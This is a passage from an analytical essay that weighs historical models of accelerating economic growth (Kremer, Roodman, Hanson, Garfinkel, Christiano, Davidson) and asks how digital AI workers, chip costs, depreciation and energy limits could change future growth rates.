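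Roodman's estimate of B, about 0.55, is well below the 1 of Kremer's simple model, but still enough for output to reach infinity in finite time. This is almost inevitable in the model, though Roodman had hoped that randomness would make it merely possible. Starting from 2019, he estimates the median date as 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years on either side. That range reflects uncertainty about the median, not the spread of individual simulated histories around it. It also leaves out the possibility that the equation itself is wrong, which is presumably the greater risk.

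Roodman looked for signs of this by fitting the model only to data before a given date and simulating what came next. With data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. The model also underestimated growth up to 1870, even with the 1820 figure included in the data, and growth up to 1913. For all four dates since 1990, growth was unusually low compared with the simulations. If the model were right, the results would be spread evenly between high and low, with no runs of either.

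These runs matter more than the good overall fit, because Roodman chose the parameters for that fit to match the same data. He concludes that growth in the 19th century broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. A single jump to a higher growth rate would also produce a rapid rise followed by a plateau.

### Starting from today's growth rate

Davidson, in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, asks whether to trust the model's median date of 2043 for explosive growth. The date is so early partly because growth in the model depends only on the size of the economy, not on how fast it has grown in recent years.

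On a hyperbolic curve, the annual growth rate is 1 divided by the product of B and the number of years left until output becomes infinite. Roodman's curve has a B of 0.55 and reaches infinity in 2047, so it implies growth of about 6.5% in 2019. In his data, output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of about 3.7% a year. An economy on his curve would reach 30% annual growth around 2041, but one with the same B that was growing at 3% in 2020 would reach it in the mid-2070s.

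Davidson's variant of the model makes a correction of this kind, and its median date is about 40 years later than Roodman's.

Even the later date assumes that growth starts accelerating again immediately, although it has not risen with each doubling of output for half a century. The correction shows how sensitive the forecast is to recent experience, but not whether the historical relationship still holds.

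### Doubts about the early figures

The most thorough criticism of the historical data is Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). Garfinkel found very little support for the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the 20th century. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all go back to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

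Whether growth appears to have accelerated can depend on a single population estimate. In Kremer's table, the population takes about 1,850 years to double between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, and about 1,130 years between then and 1500, so growth accelerated. If the true population in the year 1 was 255 million instead of 170 million, the first doubling time becomes about 1,670 years and the second about 2,040, so growth slowed down. An error of that size, 50%, is quite possible for an estimate of world population two thousand years ago. Kremer's own comparison runs to 1600. With his figures, the growth rate roughly doubles after the year 1, but with the higher estimate it rises by only about a seventh.

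Evidence for sudden jumps can be just as unreliable. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for times when world output began to double much faster than ever before, and found one between 4000 and 3000 BCE. Output estimates for that period are essentially population estimates, and Kremer's table has the population growing from exactly 7 million to exactly 14 million in that millennium. These are among the numbers that Garfinkel traced to the speculative paragraph, so if we don't accept them as evidence of a smooth curve, we shouldn't accept them as evidence of a jump.

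Garfinkel therefore turned to archaeological data that he believes economists had not analysed before. Archaeologists can date organic remains by their radioactive carbon, and periods with many dated remains probably had more people. Several regional series of these dates show isolated bursts of growth, which the researchers who compiled them often connect with the start of intensive farming. Garfinkel considers the best-grounded data to be at least weakly in tension with steady acceleration. But he is not very confident in those data either, and he concludes overall that we know very little about growth before modern times.

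He also has doubts about Kremer's explanation. The model may no longer predict acceleration when it uses more recent data on how hard it is to find new ideas. Some reading on the history of farming persuaded him that the model gives innovation too large a role, since premodern output also grew because people cleared new land, spread existing crops and acquired more draft animals.

Growth increased greatly in the centuries around the industrial revolution. Garfinkel thinks a one-off transition explains this at least as well as a long accelerating trend does. In his view, growth could have been slow and irregular for thousands of years, then risen over a few centuries to a new level because several conditions changed together.

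### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, had already worked out a version with more than one step. He describes the last two million years as a series of periods with roughly steady growth, each much faster than the last. A draft from May 2000 gives these figures for his preferred model:

| Mode | Doubling time | Largest part of the economy from |
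|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

A new mode starts as a small, fast-growing part of the economy, so at first it makes almost no difference to total growth. As its share increases, the overall growth rate rises to nearly the new mode's rate and then stays there. Hanson found that the change from hunting to farming was sharp, probably because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. The change from farming to industry was much more gradual, because machines made farms more productive and better farming freed workers for factories.

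Hanson's model fits the data with an average error of 1.7%, against 10% for a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2004. But his model has about eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has three, so his was almost certain to fit better. Hanson also checked what he could have predicted in 1900. A simpler version of his model, which adds up four exponential curves, forecasts a 35-fold rise in output over the 20th century, close to the actual 37-fold rise. His preferred version forecasts only a 22-fold rise.

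That preferred version also implies that growth should now be moving towards a doubling every 6.3 years, or almost 12% a year. The actual doubling time was about 15 years, which Hanson explained by suggesting that the economy was still in the middle of a slow transition. But the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years, so if anything growth has slowed.

His forecast assumes that the next mode will outpace industry by as much as earlier modes outpaced their predecessors. In the preferred model, each mode was roughly 150 to 240 times as fast as the one before, which would give the next economy a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. If the transition became noticeable in 2041, by 2047 output would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. In the December 2000 version, he writes more cautiously that the pattern "weakly suggests" a mode with a doubling time of days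 within the next century.

The narrow range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks comes from three past transitions, including the one from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human populations. It also depends on the model. When Hanson applies the same reasoning to his sum of four exponentials, he gets doubling times between about 18 days and 4 years. The timing is even less certain. The preferred model gives 1976, 1996 and 2072 as possible dates for the next transition, depending on the earlier mode used for comparison. Another assumption about what the modes have in common gives dates between 2067 and 2120.

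### Christiano's reply to Garfinkel

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had argued that past growth makes further acceleration likely, largely accepted Garfinkel's criticism of the early figures. He agreed that an error of 50% or more in the population of the year 1 would destroy the evidence for acceleration between 10,000 BCE and 1500. But he did not think this counted against continuous acceleration, because throwing out bad data leaves us more uncertain and should return us to what we would have believed without them.

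Christiano still counts that as continuous acceleration. A model with three separate growth rates and two transitions has more adjustable numbers than Roodman's, so he considers any particular version of it less likely before looking at the evidence. He also suspects that people take it seriously mainly because they have always heard of an agricultural and an industrial revolution. He argues that if the early numbers are guesswork, this traditional picture may be too, so Garfinkel cannot reject the numbers and still rely on the picture.

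Christiano puts more weight on the period after 1500, where the data are better. His essay *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output took. The doubling that ended in 1570 took about 600 years. The next six took 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, the last ending in 1975. Doublings since then have taken 20 years or more. Christiano finds that three constant growth rates fit this record terribly, because the growth rate kept rising for four centuries instead of settling at a new level.

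Garfinkel answered that he would not expect two clean exponential curves during a transition. If the change took several hundred years and reached different countries at different times, the world total would also seem to accelerate continuously. He mentioned potatoes and maize, which spread from the Americas after 1500 and may have caused much of the population growth in the following centuries. That would be a one-time accident of history. I find this partly convincing, because a slow transition and a hyperbola look very similar while growth is rising and differ mainly before and after. The data from before 1500 are too poor to decide between them. Growth levelled off after 1975, as we would expect if a transition had finished, though the levelling may have a separate cause.

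Christiano was also unpersuaded by the archaeological series. People who take up farming leave different remains, so a change in the number of dated objects may not reflect a change in population. He noted that Garfinkel could fit each series with two growth rates, but the switch between rates came at a different time in each. In Christiano's experiments, random growth with continuous acceleration often produced curves that two growth rates seemed to fit well.

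The two disagreed less about farming. Christiano accepted that growth could jump when the food people produce overtakes the food they find, because food production can grow quickly while the supply of found food hardly grows at all. He had never seen a similarly clear reason for a later jump. Garfinkel listed many differences between farming and industrial economies, including sources of energy, education, political institutions and organised research. But Christiano pointed out that many causes changing at different times should produce gradual acceleration, so a jump also requires a reason for them to change together.

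One such reason is a chain reaction. Garfinkel cited the economic historian Robert Allen's account of Britain, in which expanding trade raised English wages, high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and the machines supported further research. This account is plausible, but it was written after the event and begins with a long period of rising growth that itself needs explaining.

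### B equal to 1 or merely above 0

Roodman said he mostly agreed with Christiano and raised a more technical objection. Garfinkel's hypothesis was that the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, so B = 1. But output also accelerates to infinity if B is 0.5 or 0.1, so showing that Kremer's value of 1 is wrong would not refute the case for acceleration. Roodman's own estimate of B, 0.55, is evidence against B = 1.

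This criticism of how Garfinkel stated his hypothesis is fair, and it matters a good deal for forecasts. When B is 1, output has to double a little over three times for growth to rise from 3% to 30%, about half as many doublings as when B is 0.55. When B is 0.1, the economy in practice resembles one with steady growth. Any B above zero makes output in the model become infinite in finite time, but that isn't enough to produce explosive growth within any period that people plan for.

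Even allowing for this objection, the early evidence is weak. Garfinkel also estimated B from the population data up to 1700 without assuming a value for it, and got a range from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean steady exponential growth throughout the period before the industrial revolution, but also values large enough for rapid acceleration. Christiano argued that a regression on growth rates in many short periods is too sensitive to noise, and that comparing growth over a few long periods would be better. But those comparisons depend heavily on a handful of population estimates, such as the one for the year 1. Garfinkel himself gave his result little weight because the data are so unreliable.

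Roodman's other complaint was that most people in this debate never say what would count as a bad fit. Anyone can draw an S-curve, or any other shape, through the data and call the remaining differences errors. A proper test requires assumptions about those errors, for example that they are not systematically positive in one century and negative in the next. Kremer had checked for such patterns, so Roodman thought Garfinkel was too dismissive of Kremer's regressions. But Roodman's own test found the runs of high and low growth since 1820, and he accepted that growth may well accelerate in episodes. He would also give significant weight to the possibility that all of the episodes are in the past. He wanted a theory of why they happen, with equations that produce jumps without someone putting them in by hand.

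### One law or several unrelated processes

Korinek doubts that past growth has to follow a single law. Its acceleration may have come from "several completely separate economic processes" that happened to follow one another. Even the steady growth of the last two centuries could be a coincidence of this kind. He compares this with the size of living things. The step from single cells to many-celled bodies and the later appearance of dinosaurs had different causes, so a biologist could not have used a smooth curve through both to work out how large the next animals could be.

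Garfinkel's description of the three economic eras suggests what the separate processes might have been. Before farming, population may have depended mostly on human evolution and the climate. Farming societies grew by clearing land, breeding crops and raising animals, and industrial societies grew by using fossil fuels and doing organised research. More people having more ideas could have contributed to growth in all three eras. But if it contributed little in the first two, a single B fitted to all three would not describe any particular process.

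This suggestion is hard to refute, because any long history can be divided into pieces that each get their own explanation. For this reason, Kremer preferred a simple theory that predicts faster growth at larger populations and is consistent with the long record over a list of historical events. His argument is weaker because the record before 1500 is too poor to have contradicted the theory. The ranking of the isolated regions is better evidence, since it could easily have come out differently, but it supports only the claim that more people produce more ideas.

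### What the readings imply for another acceleration

The reading most favourable to Davidson is that the ideas loop produced one continuous acceleration until something interrupted it. In that case, if AI systems restored the loop, growth should rise with each doubling of output, though not necessarily by the historical 46%, because the AI loop would have its own λ, β and f. But when Roodman added natural resources to this type of model and let growth deplete them, output shot upwards and then collapsed. He takes the tendency towards infinity as a sign that the system is unstable, and thinks a plunge is as real a possibility as a spike.

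Hanson's growth modes also allow for a large speed-up, and he mentions computers that replace most human labour as a possible cause. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* observes that a history of growth modes raises the question of whether another one might follow. But growth would accelerate only during the transition. Christiano gives the example of an automated sector that doubles every one or two years. By the time it makes up a tenth of the economy, it adds about five percentage points to overall growth, and a year or two later about ten. The economy's growth rate then approaches that of the automated sector and stops rising, unless the automated sector itself speeds up. For several years, an observer could not tell from total output whether this was a step to a new steady rate or the start of hyperbolic growth.

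If the industrial revolution was a one-off change, the record contains perhaps one well-documented case of growth moving to a much higher level, and its causes may have little to do with AI. That case would still be a reason not to assume that 3% growth must continue, but it would give little reason to expect another jump. Someone who accepts this reading can still think that AI will cause explosive growth, but they have to base that view on what machines could do in production and research.

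Korinek would divide his confidence between continued exponential growth, accelerating growth and neither pattern holding in future, which seems about right given the data. The evidence shows that growth rates can change enormously, and the isolated regions give some support to the idea that more minds lead to faster progress. But it does not establish that B was above zero before 1500, let alone give a value of B that would carry over from farmers in 5000 BCE to data centres.

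## Why growth stopped accelerating

In the richest countries, growth stopped accelerating more than a century ago. AI would bring acceleration back only if it removed whatever had ended it. If growth levelled off because people began to have fewer children, machines that multiply as output rises could replace the missing people. If it levelled off because research became much harder, AI researchers would face the same difficulty. If the Industrial Revolution was a single jump, growth levelled off because the jump was over, and AI would have no earlier acceleration to restore.

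### Steady growth at the frontier

Economists often use the United States to represent the frontier, the countries with the most advanced technology and the highest incomes. US income per person has grown by about 1.8% a year since 1870, with the Great Depression as the only major interruption. By 2016, the average American was about 14 times richer than in 1870. Growth had sped up during the 19th century, but it has shown no upward trend since about 1900, and since 2000 it has been slower. France shows a similar pattern. When Roodman fitted his model to French incomes, every figure after 1870 fell below the model's median forecast.

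World output is a less reliable guide than output at the frontier, because poor countries can grow quickly by adopting existing technology. World output rose 5.4-fold in the 50 years after 1970, and frontier output rose 10- to 15-fold in about 120 years, both without growth accelerating. Davidson compares this lack of acceleration with two earlier pauses in the (unreliable) long-run data, after which growth picked up again. But world output rose by only 70% during the pause from 200 BCE to 1000 CE, and not at all between 1200 and 1400. If growth depends on the size of the economy, we wouldn't expect much acceleration in either period. A tenfold rise without acceleration is much harder to put down to chance.

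Frontier countries also had advantages that should have raised growth. They spent a rising share of output on research, and they opened jobs to women and black workers whom employers had kept out. One estimate Davidson cites attributes 20 to 40% of recent American growth in output per person to this better use of talent. So whatever ended the acceleration was strong enough to offset these advantages.

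### Smaller families

Charles Jones's 2001 model of long-run growth includes the demographic transition, which broke the link from higher output to more people around 1880. As Davidson describes it, people divide their time between producing goods, doing research and raising children, and the supply of land is fixed. At very low incomes, the population barely grows. As incomes rise, fewer people die, and parents need less time to earn enough to live on, so they have more time for children. Population growth rises, more people have ideas, and economic growth accelerates. But above a certain income, work pays so well that people choose it over having more children. Death rates are already low, so population growth falls. Jones sets lower limits on birth and death rates, which make population growth constant in the long run, and income growth then becomes constant too. The model reproduces the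 sudden rise in living standards around the Industrial Revolution better when it includes improvements in institutions such as patents, which raise researchers' share of income.

Oded Galor and David Weil published a model in 2000 in which fast technological progress, rather than high income, leads to smaller families. Parents can have many children or spend more time educating a few. When technology changes quickly, education pays better, so they have fewer children and educate them more. At first this speeds up growth, because educated people have more ideas. Later, the smaller number of people slows it down. If growth falls too far, education pays less, parents have more children again, and growth recovers. The growth rate therefore returns to a steady level.

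Neither mechanism would apply to machines that could do all human work. Data centres don't take up parents' time, and high wages are a reason to build more. But someone still has to choose to build them. Many people in the 20th century could have afforded more children than their grandparents had, but spent the money on other things. Davidson expects AI to reverse the demographic transition, assuming that people put a constant share of output into new AI systems, as economists usually assume for other machines.

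The timing fits the demographic explanation fairly well in the United States, where growth levelled off within a couple of decades of 1880. It fits less well in England, where total output seems to have grown steadily from about 1800, before birth rates began their long fall. The rate was somewhat higher after the First World War. However, England also used ideas from elsewhere, so one country's record is a weak test of a feedback loop that works across many countries.

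### Steady growth from a growing research workforce

Growth in Jones's model stays constant in the long run only because the population keeps growing. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth because research inside the model produces new technology, but the long-run growth rate depends on how fast the population grows. Because ideas get harder to find, technology in the long run grows only λ/β times as fast as the research workforce. If λ is 1 and β is 3, a workforce that grows by 3% a year makes technology grow by 1%. If the workforce grows by only 1.5%, technology growth eventually falls to 0.5%. If the workforce stops growing, technology still improves, but its growth rate falls from 1% to 0.5% after about 33 years and to 0.25% after a century.

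Davidson thinks it about 75% likely that population growth is the ultimate explanation for the steady growth of the past century. He prefers this theory, known as semi-endogenous growth, partly because its rivals need an unlikely coincidence. In Romer's 1990 model, for example, the parameter β has to be exactly zero. If it were slightly higher, a constant number of researchers would produce less and less growth, and if it were slightly lower, growth would explode. Semi-endogenous growth needs only that the population grow at a roughly steady rate, as it did. Korinek gives this argument less weight. He points out that any theory that predicts something imposes exact conditions, as Newton's physics does, and he would judge a theory by whether its conditions are plausible and fit the evidence.

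The evidence is mixed, because population growth at the frontier slowed somewhat during the 20th century but income growth did not clearly slow until about 2000. One possible reason is that a growing share of workers went into research. John Fernald and Charles Jones estimated in 2014 that this shift accounted for 58% of American growth since 1950, and better education for another 20%. Neither source can last forever. The share of workers in research, for example, cannot exceed 100%. The United Nations also expects population growth to slow considerably this century. Davidson cites a 2017 projection of average income growth of only 0.45% a year until 2100, even without allowing for slower population growth. If AI does not become capable enough to replace workers widely, he sees about a 65% chance that growth will fall to the bottom of its recent range or below it.

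AI could therefore make a large difference without restoring acceleration. In the example with β = 3, a stock of AI researchers that grew by a steady 3% a year would keep technology growing at 1% a year, regardless of birth rates. Technology would accelerate indefinitely only if the stock grew faster and faster.

### Harder research

Growth may instead have levelled off because research became harder. Doubling research eventually quadruples the level of technology if β is 0.5, the value Jones used for the long-run record, but raises it by only 25% if β is 3.1, the modern estimate. If such a rise in β ended the acceleration, doubling research with AI would also bring only the smaller gain.

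Davidson asks what would have happened if population had kept responding to output, even with the steep diminishing returns of the 20th century. In the models of Kremer and Jones, growth would have kept accelerating as long as land accounted for less than about a third of output. The condition for acceleration is even easier to meet in Roodman's model, where the modern data imply a β of 4. If land's share is a tenth, growth in that model accelerates for any β below 10.

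Davidson then considers the reverse case, in which population grows at a steady rate regardless of output. In Jones's model and in a later version of Kremer's, growth then becomes steady for any β above zero. Changing β between the ancient and modern values affects the long-run growth rate, but only population's response to output determines whether growth keeps accelerating. Davidson concludes that the demographic transition was probably the main reason growth stopped accelerating, and that the increasing difficulty of research was at most a contributing cause.

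This conclusion is about whether growth accelerates at all, but the amount of acceleration matters too. Suppose that population responds to output, λ is 1, and the economy starts out growing at 3% a year. The equation B = λ − βf then gives these growth rates once output has risen tenfold:

| Land's share of output (f) | Growth with β = 0.5 | Growth with β = 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 15% |
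| 30% | 21% | 3.5% |
| 33.3% | 20% | 2.8% |

In the second row, growth still accelerates with the steeper returns, but only from 3% to 3.5%, which would be hard to tell from steady growth. In that case, research getting harder could by itself have produced something close to the record since 1900. But a land share of 30% is far too high for a modern industrial economy, so the first row, which supports Davidson's conclusion, is the better guide.

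The first row also describes growth that a human population could never have produced. In these models, population has to keep pace with output, but a human population that doubles every 25 years grows by only 2.8% a year. Even without a demographic transition, growth in Jones's model would hit such a limit, because each child takes up a fixed amount of a parent's time. Acceleration would therefore have ended at a growth rate of a few percent, close to the rate the world actually reached. Smaller families may have affected when acceleration ended more than whether it did. This strengthens the case that AI-driven growth could accelerate, since machines wouldn't face that limit.

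The reverse case is less convincing, because growth can take a very long time to become steady. Suppose research grows by 3% a year regardless of output, as it might when a rising share of workers become researchers. With a β of 0.5, technology growth would eventually settle at 6%. Starting from 1%, it would reach 2.8% after 50 years and 4.8% after 100. On these assumptions, growth would have accelerated throughout the 20th century, despite the demographic transition.

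In Roodman's model, the demographic transition alone might not have ended the acceleration. Machines account for about 40% of output, and they can keep accumulating when population stops responding to economic growth. Growth then keeps accelerating unless β is above 1.67. Roodman's full record implies a β below that threshold, although the data since 1000 CE imply one above it. Davidson answers that 120 years without acceleration are strong evidence against such a low value today. That is probably right, but it means that steady growth required steeply diminishing returns to research (a high β) as well as smaller families, so the end of the acceleration isn't evidence that the growing difficulty of research played only a minor part.

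The counterfactual also rests on models that all assume people produce the ideas that drive growth, so we should expect growth in them to stop accelerating once population no longer responds to output. If the ideas loop drove past growth, the counterfactual can help us judge whether acceleration ended because families got smaller or because research got harder. But it cannot show that the loop drove past growth. That requires separate evidence, such as Kremer's comparison of isolated regions. Davidson considers it reasonable to be uncertain about why acceleration ended.

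If growth stopped accelerating mainly because research got harder, AI might still make it accelerate again, because an economy run by machines would have few fixed inputs. Growth would accelerate less than the ancient record suggests, as the first row of the table shows. Davidson adds that research may not stay this hard, since progress could become easier again for a time or AI tools could help researchers find better ideas.

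### The Industrial Revolution as a structural break

Both explanations so far assume that growth would have continued to accelerate if nothing had stopped it. Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott's 2002 model has no such tendency. As Davidson summarises it, technology improves at an assumed rate, so more people don't lead to more ideas. At first, production depends heavily on land, and each additional worker adds less than the one before. Once technology is good enough, firms find it profitable to switch to methods that need less land. Growth rises during the switch and levels off because the switch is complete.

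Korinek also prefers a structural break as the explanation. When Davidson asked reviewers whether he was relying too much on the demographic transition, Korinek answered that the basic relationships in the economy had changed at the start of the Industrial Revolution. On this view, explaining the steady growth since 1900 doesn't require a special cause around 1880.

The 19th century is harder to explain on this view because American growth kept rising for most of it, although French incomes show something like a jump around 1800 and English output has grown fairly steadily since then. For the view to hold, a break that began in Britain before 1800 must have spread slowly from country to country, as Garfinkel supposes.

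If the break explanation is right, more people never caused growth to accelerate, so the comparison between people and AI systems is much weaker. AI could still cause another break by making production less dependent on human workers, as industry made it less dependent on land in Hansen and Prescott's model. Growth might then rise to a new steady rate or keep accelerating, but we can't tell which from the first break.

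Korinek accepts that growth could accelerate if machines replaced workers, because the economy could then accumulate labour. But he would count that replacement as another structural break, so we could not use past growth rates to predict when it would happen unless workers had been getting steadily easier to replace over the past two centuries. When he reviewed the report, he saw no clear sign of this in the data.

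## How AI labour differs from human labour

When food was plentiful, farming societies raised more children. An automated economy would instead spend part of its output on chips, robots and power stations. In both economies, higher output leads to more workers, who raise output further, so growth could accelerate. But human and AI workers differ in how long they take to produce, what they cost and what limits their number.

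The comparison is partly hypothetical, because no AI system can yet replace a worker in every task. *GATE* (2025), a model that links investment in computing to automation and growth, separates two ways of adding AI labour. More chips provide more digital workers for the tasks AI can already do, and better AI raises the share of tasks it can do. The first is the closer parallel to population growth, so suppose for now that AI can do every task. (Tasks it can't do could hold back the total however many digital workers there were.)

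### A workforce that output can buy

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimate how fast a stock of digital workers could grow even if technology stood still. They use a standard production formula:

Y = A · L^0.7 · K^0.3

L is the number of workers, human or digital, and K is the value of machines and buildings. They choose A to match the United States in 2019, when 180 million workers with $70 trillion of capital produced about $20 trillion. A fraction s of output goes into new digital workers and new machines, and each digital worker costs c dollars. Once digital workers far outnumber people, growth settles at

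growth rate = 1262 · s · c^(−0.7)

With c at $15,000 and s at 20%, roughly the saving rate of Western countries, this gives 30% a year.

In the best mix of inputs, a digital worker costing $15,000 works with about $6,400 of other machines, and together they produce about $32,000 a year. Every $100 invested therefore yields about $150 of output a year. If the economy reinvests a fifth of that output, its inputs grow by 30% a year, and output grows with them. An American worker in 2019 produced more than three times as much as the digital worker, but with about $390,000 of capital.

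Since technology is constant and every input can accumulate, B is zero in this model. Growth is explosive without accelerating.

The $15,000 figure is based on an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and it assumes that AI software is equally efficient. At the higher estimate of 10^16 operations, a digital worker costs ten times as much and the formula gives growth of 6%. Erdil and Besiroglu also leave out robots. They cite a price of about $100,000 for an industrial welding robot, and if every digital worker needed one, growth would be about 7%. Robot prices may well fall as production expands, but nobody knows how far. Denain and Rivière point out in *How fast could robot production scale up* that software can spread almost instantly, whereas factories have to build each robot.

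### Raising people and building machines

A person takes about two decades to become a worker, while chips take far less time to put to use once they exist. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that the cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months in early 2025 to start earning money from delivered hardware, and only weeks by the end of that year. Building the data centre and connecting it to power takes longer.

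In one version of Erdil and Besiroglu's model, spending turns into usable inputs only gradually. Growth that would be 30% without a delay would be 24% with an average delay of one year, 19% with three years, and 10% with 20 years, which is about the time it takes to raise a person. A constant delay makes each doubling take longer, but it doesn't make later doublings slower than earlier ones.

Biology also limits growth, because a human population can hardly grow by more than about 3% a year, however much food there is. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that this would limit output growth to about 1.5 times that rate, or 4 to 5% a year. The values they assume for research should give 2.4 times, or about 7%, but the modern estimate of how fast ideas get harder to find brings the figure back to about 1.5. The limit on population growth eventually ends any acceleration in output growth.

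AI labour has no known ceiling of this kind. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity that chip companies sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. That is slower than in 2023, when it grew about sixfold, but still far faster than any human population could grow.

### Parents and investors

Parents don't usually have children to earn a return on them, and in rich countries higher wages have gone with smaller families. Higher wages make a digital worker more valuable to investors, because its owner can charge more for its work. With AI, higher output therefore still leads to more labour, which affects the shape of growth.

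In the digital-worker model, growth is proportional to the saving rate, so an economy that invests 40% of its output, as some East Asian countries have, grows twice as fast as one that invests 20%. But increases in the saving rate can't keep speeding up growth indefinitely, because an economy can't invest more than all of its output.

Investors can also stop adding digital workers far more quickly than a population can stop growing. If they expect digital workers to earn less than they cost, they can cancel next year's orders. They may also prefer to consume rather than invest. Erdil and Besiroglu note that saving could rise if AI concentrated wealth among people who save a lot, or fall if people spent more now because they expected to be much richer.

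Workers' own consumption also affects growth. Farm workers near subsistence had to eat most of what they produced, and only the remainder could support a larger population. A digital worker's upkeep is mainly electricity, which is still substantial. In Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, a $30,000 chip uses another $30,000 of energy over three years. The rest of what the chip earns goes to its owner, who can reinvest all of it. Growth is faster if owners do so, but not if they spend the money on themselves.

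AI labour also changes who consumes what the economy produces. If the human population doubles and everyone lives as before, output doubles without anyone wanting more. If the number of digital workers doubles instead, the same number of people have to buy twice as much, or the economy has to invest the difference. Erdil and Besiroglu think limited demand could make explosive growth much harder if AI did little for research. They reply that incomes already differ so much that, in most countries, giving everyone the living standard of the richest residents would multiply output many times without any new technology.

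### One training run for all copies

Teaching a million children to read costs about a million times as much as teaching one, but a company can train an AI model once and then run it on as many chips as it can afford. If training costs $10 billion, it adds $1,000 to the cost of each copy when there are ten million copies, and $10 when there are a billion. In the digital-worker formula, this drop raises growth from 29% to 30%, and making more copies after that lowers the cost of each by almost nothing. So sharing the cost of training lowers the cost of a worker once, which makes growth a little faster but doesn't keep accelerating it. The gain may be smaller still if each new model is much more expensive to train, and Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

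Selection also raises the level of output rather than its growth rate. An employer who needs a thousand engineers has to accept a range of ability, but an AI company can copy its best model a thousand times, so its average worker is as good as its best.

An AI workforce can also be improved faster than a human one. A better school system takes some forty years to reach all workers, because everyone taught under the old one has to retire first. The operator of an AI model can install a better version on all its chips at about the same time, so that the existing chips do more work.

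Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as before. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists a larger figure by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, who found that the price of a given level of AI performance on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. I know of no comparable measurement for whole jobs, and a model that gets cheaper at chess problems doesn't necessarily get cheaper at accounting.

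A single improvement of this kind raises the growth rate to a new, constant level. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, halving the cost of a digital worker raises it from 30% to 49%. Continuing improvements make growth accelerate for as long as they last, and if the economy's own research produces them, they become part of B.

### Copies that think alike

Copying can add less to research than to the production of goods. Trammell observes that doubling all the inputs to the production of goods at least doubles the goods, since a second factory can do exactly what the first one does. But if two research teams do the same work, the second adds almost nothing, because a second copy of the same blueprint is practically worthless.

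A million copies of one AI model start with the same knowledge and probably the same blind spots, so they may duplicate each other's work more often than human researchers, who have had different teachers and made different mistakes. But the copies could share results immediately, and their operators could assign them different problems or train them on different material.

Duplicated work lowers λ, the exponent on the amount of research in the growth equation. In an automated economy with fixed factors at 5% of output and β at 3.1, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 80% if λ is 1, but by only 11% if λ is 0.3. This changes the shape of growth, and may be one of the largest such changes. Existing estimates of λ come from human research and may not hold for copies of an AI model, for which nobody has measured it.

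### Chips wear out

People work for about forty years, so a country has to replace 2 to 3% of its workers each year to keep their number constant. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that a chip lasts three years. This will remain hard to check for a while because the stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of that year.

If a third of all digital workers wear out every year and have to be replaced, and labour accounts for 70% of production, their estimate of growth falls by about 23 percentage points. Their main calculation ignores this loss because they treat it as small compared with growth of 30%, which is hard to reconcile with digital workers lasting only three years. They do note in a footnote that with losses of around 30% a year, the economy would need to save 40% of its output instead of 20%.

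The formula also treats the $15,000 as the price of something that lasts, when it is the cost of a year's work. Under the same assumptions, each chip does the work of 1.6 people, so the share of a chip needed for one digital worker costs about $19,000. At that price, the formula gives growth of 26% before subtracting wear on the chips and only 2 or 3% afterwards. Saving 40% of output would bring growth after wear back up to about 28%.

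Wear on capital lowers the growth rate by roughly the same number of percentage points whatever the size of the economy. If growth is accelerating, this reduction soon becomes small compared with the growth rate. Without acceleration, replacing worn-out capital can take up most of what people save, leaving growth at a fairly ordinary rate.

Firms may also replace chips before they break because newer ones do more for the same money, which is a milder loss than breakage. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a company with a constant annual chip budget can keep expanding its capacity for years.

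### Farmland, energy and chip factories

Farm workers needed land, and more output couldn't create much more of it. Digital workers need energy, minerals, sites and chips. The shape of growth depends on whether these inputs are fixed factors too, because that determines f in the growth equation.

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that output could rise at least a hundredfold before energy or land ran out, even with no gains in efficiency. At 30% growth a year, that would take about 18 years. Sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and 1.5 million of the roughly 100 million square kilometres of habitable land are built up. Erdil and Besiroglu give no similar estimate for minerals.

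These figures measure the total energy available, but not how quickly anyone can capture it. A data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic has the computing power of 700,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, and needs 1.1 gigawatts. If each H100 does the work of 1.6 people, matching the American workforce of 180 million would take about 160 such sites and 180 gigawatts.

Power stations and chip factories are accumulable, since people can use output to build more of them, but they take years to build. If construction always took the same time, this would only slow growth down. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* considers the possibility that each tenfold increase in the computing power a company owns adds a year to the time it needs for the next expansion. A trillion-dollar cluster would then arrive around 2035 instead of 2030. If delays lengthen in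 this way, the growth rate falls as the economy gets larger. The extra year is an assumption, but longer delays for larger expansions seem plausible to me, because a company that already uses all the capacity of existing factories has to wait for someone to build new ones.

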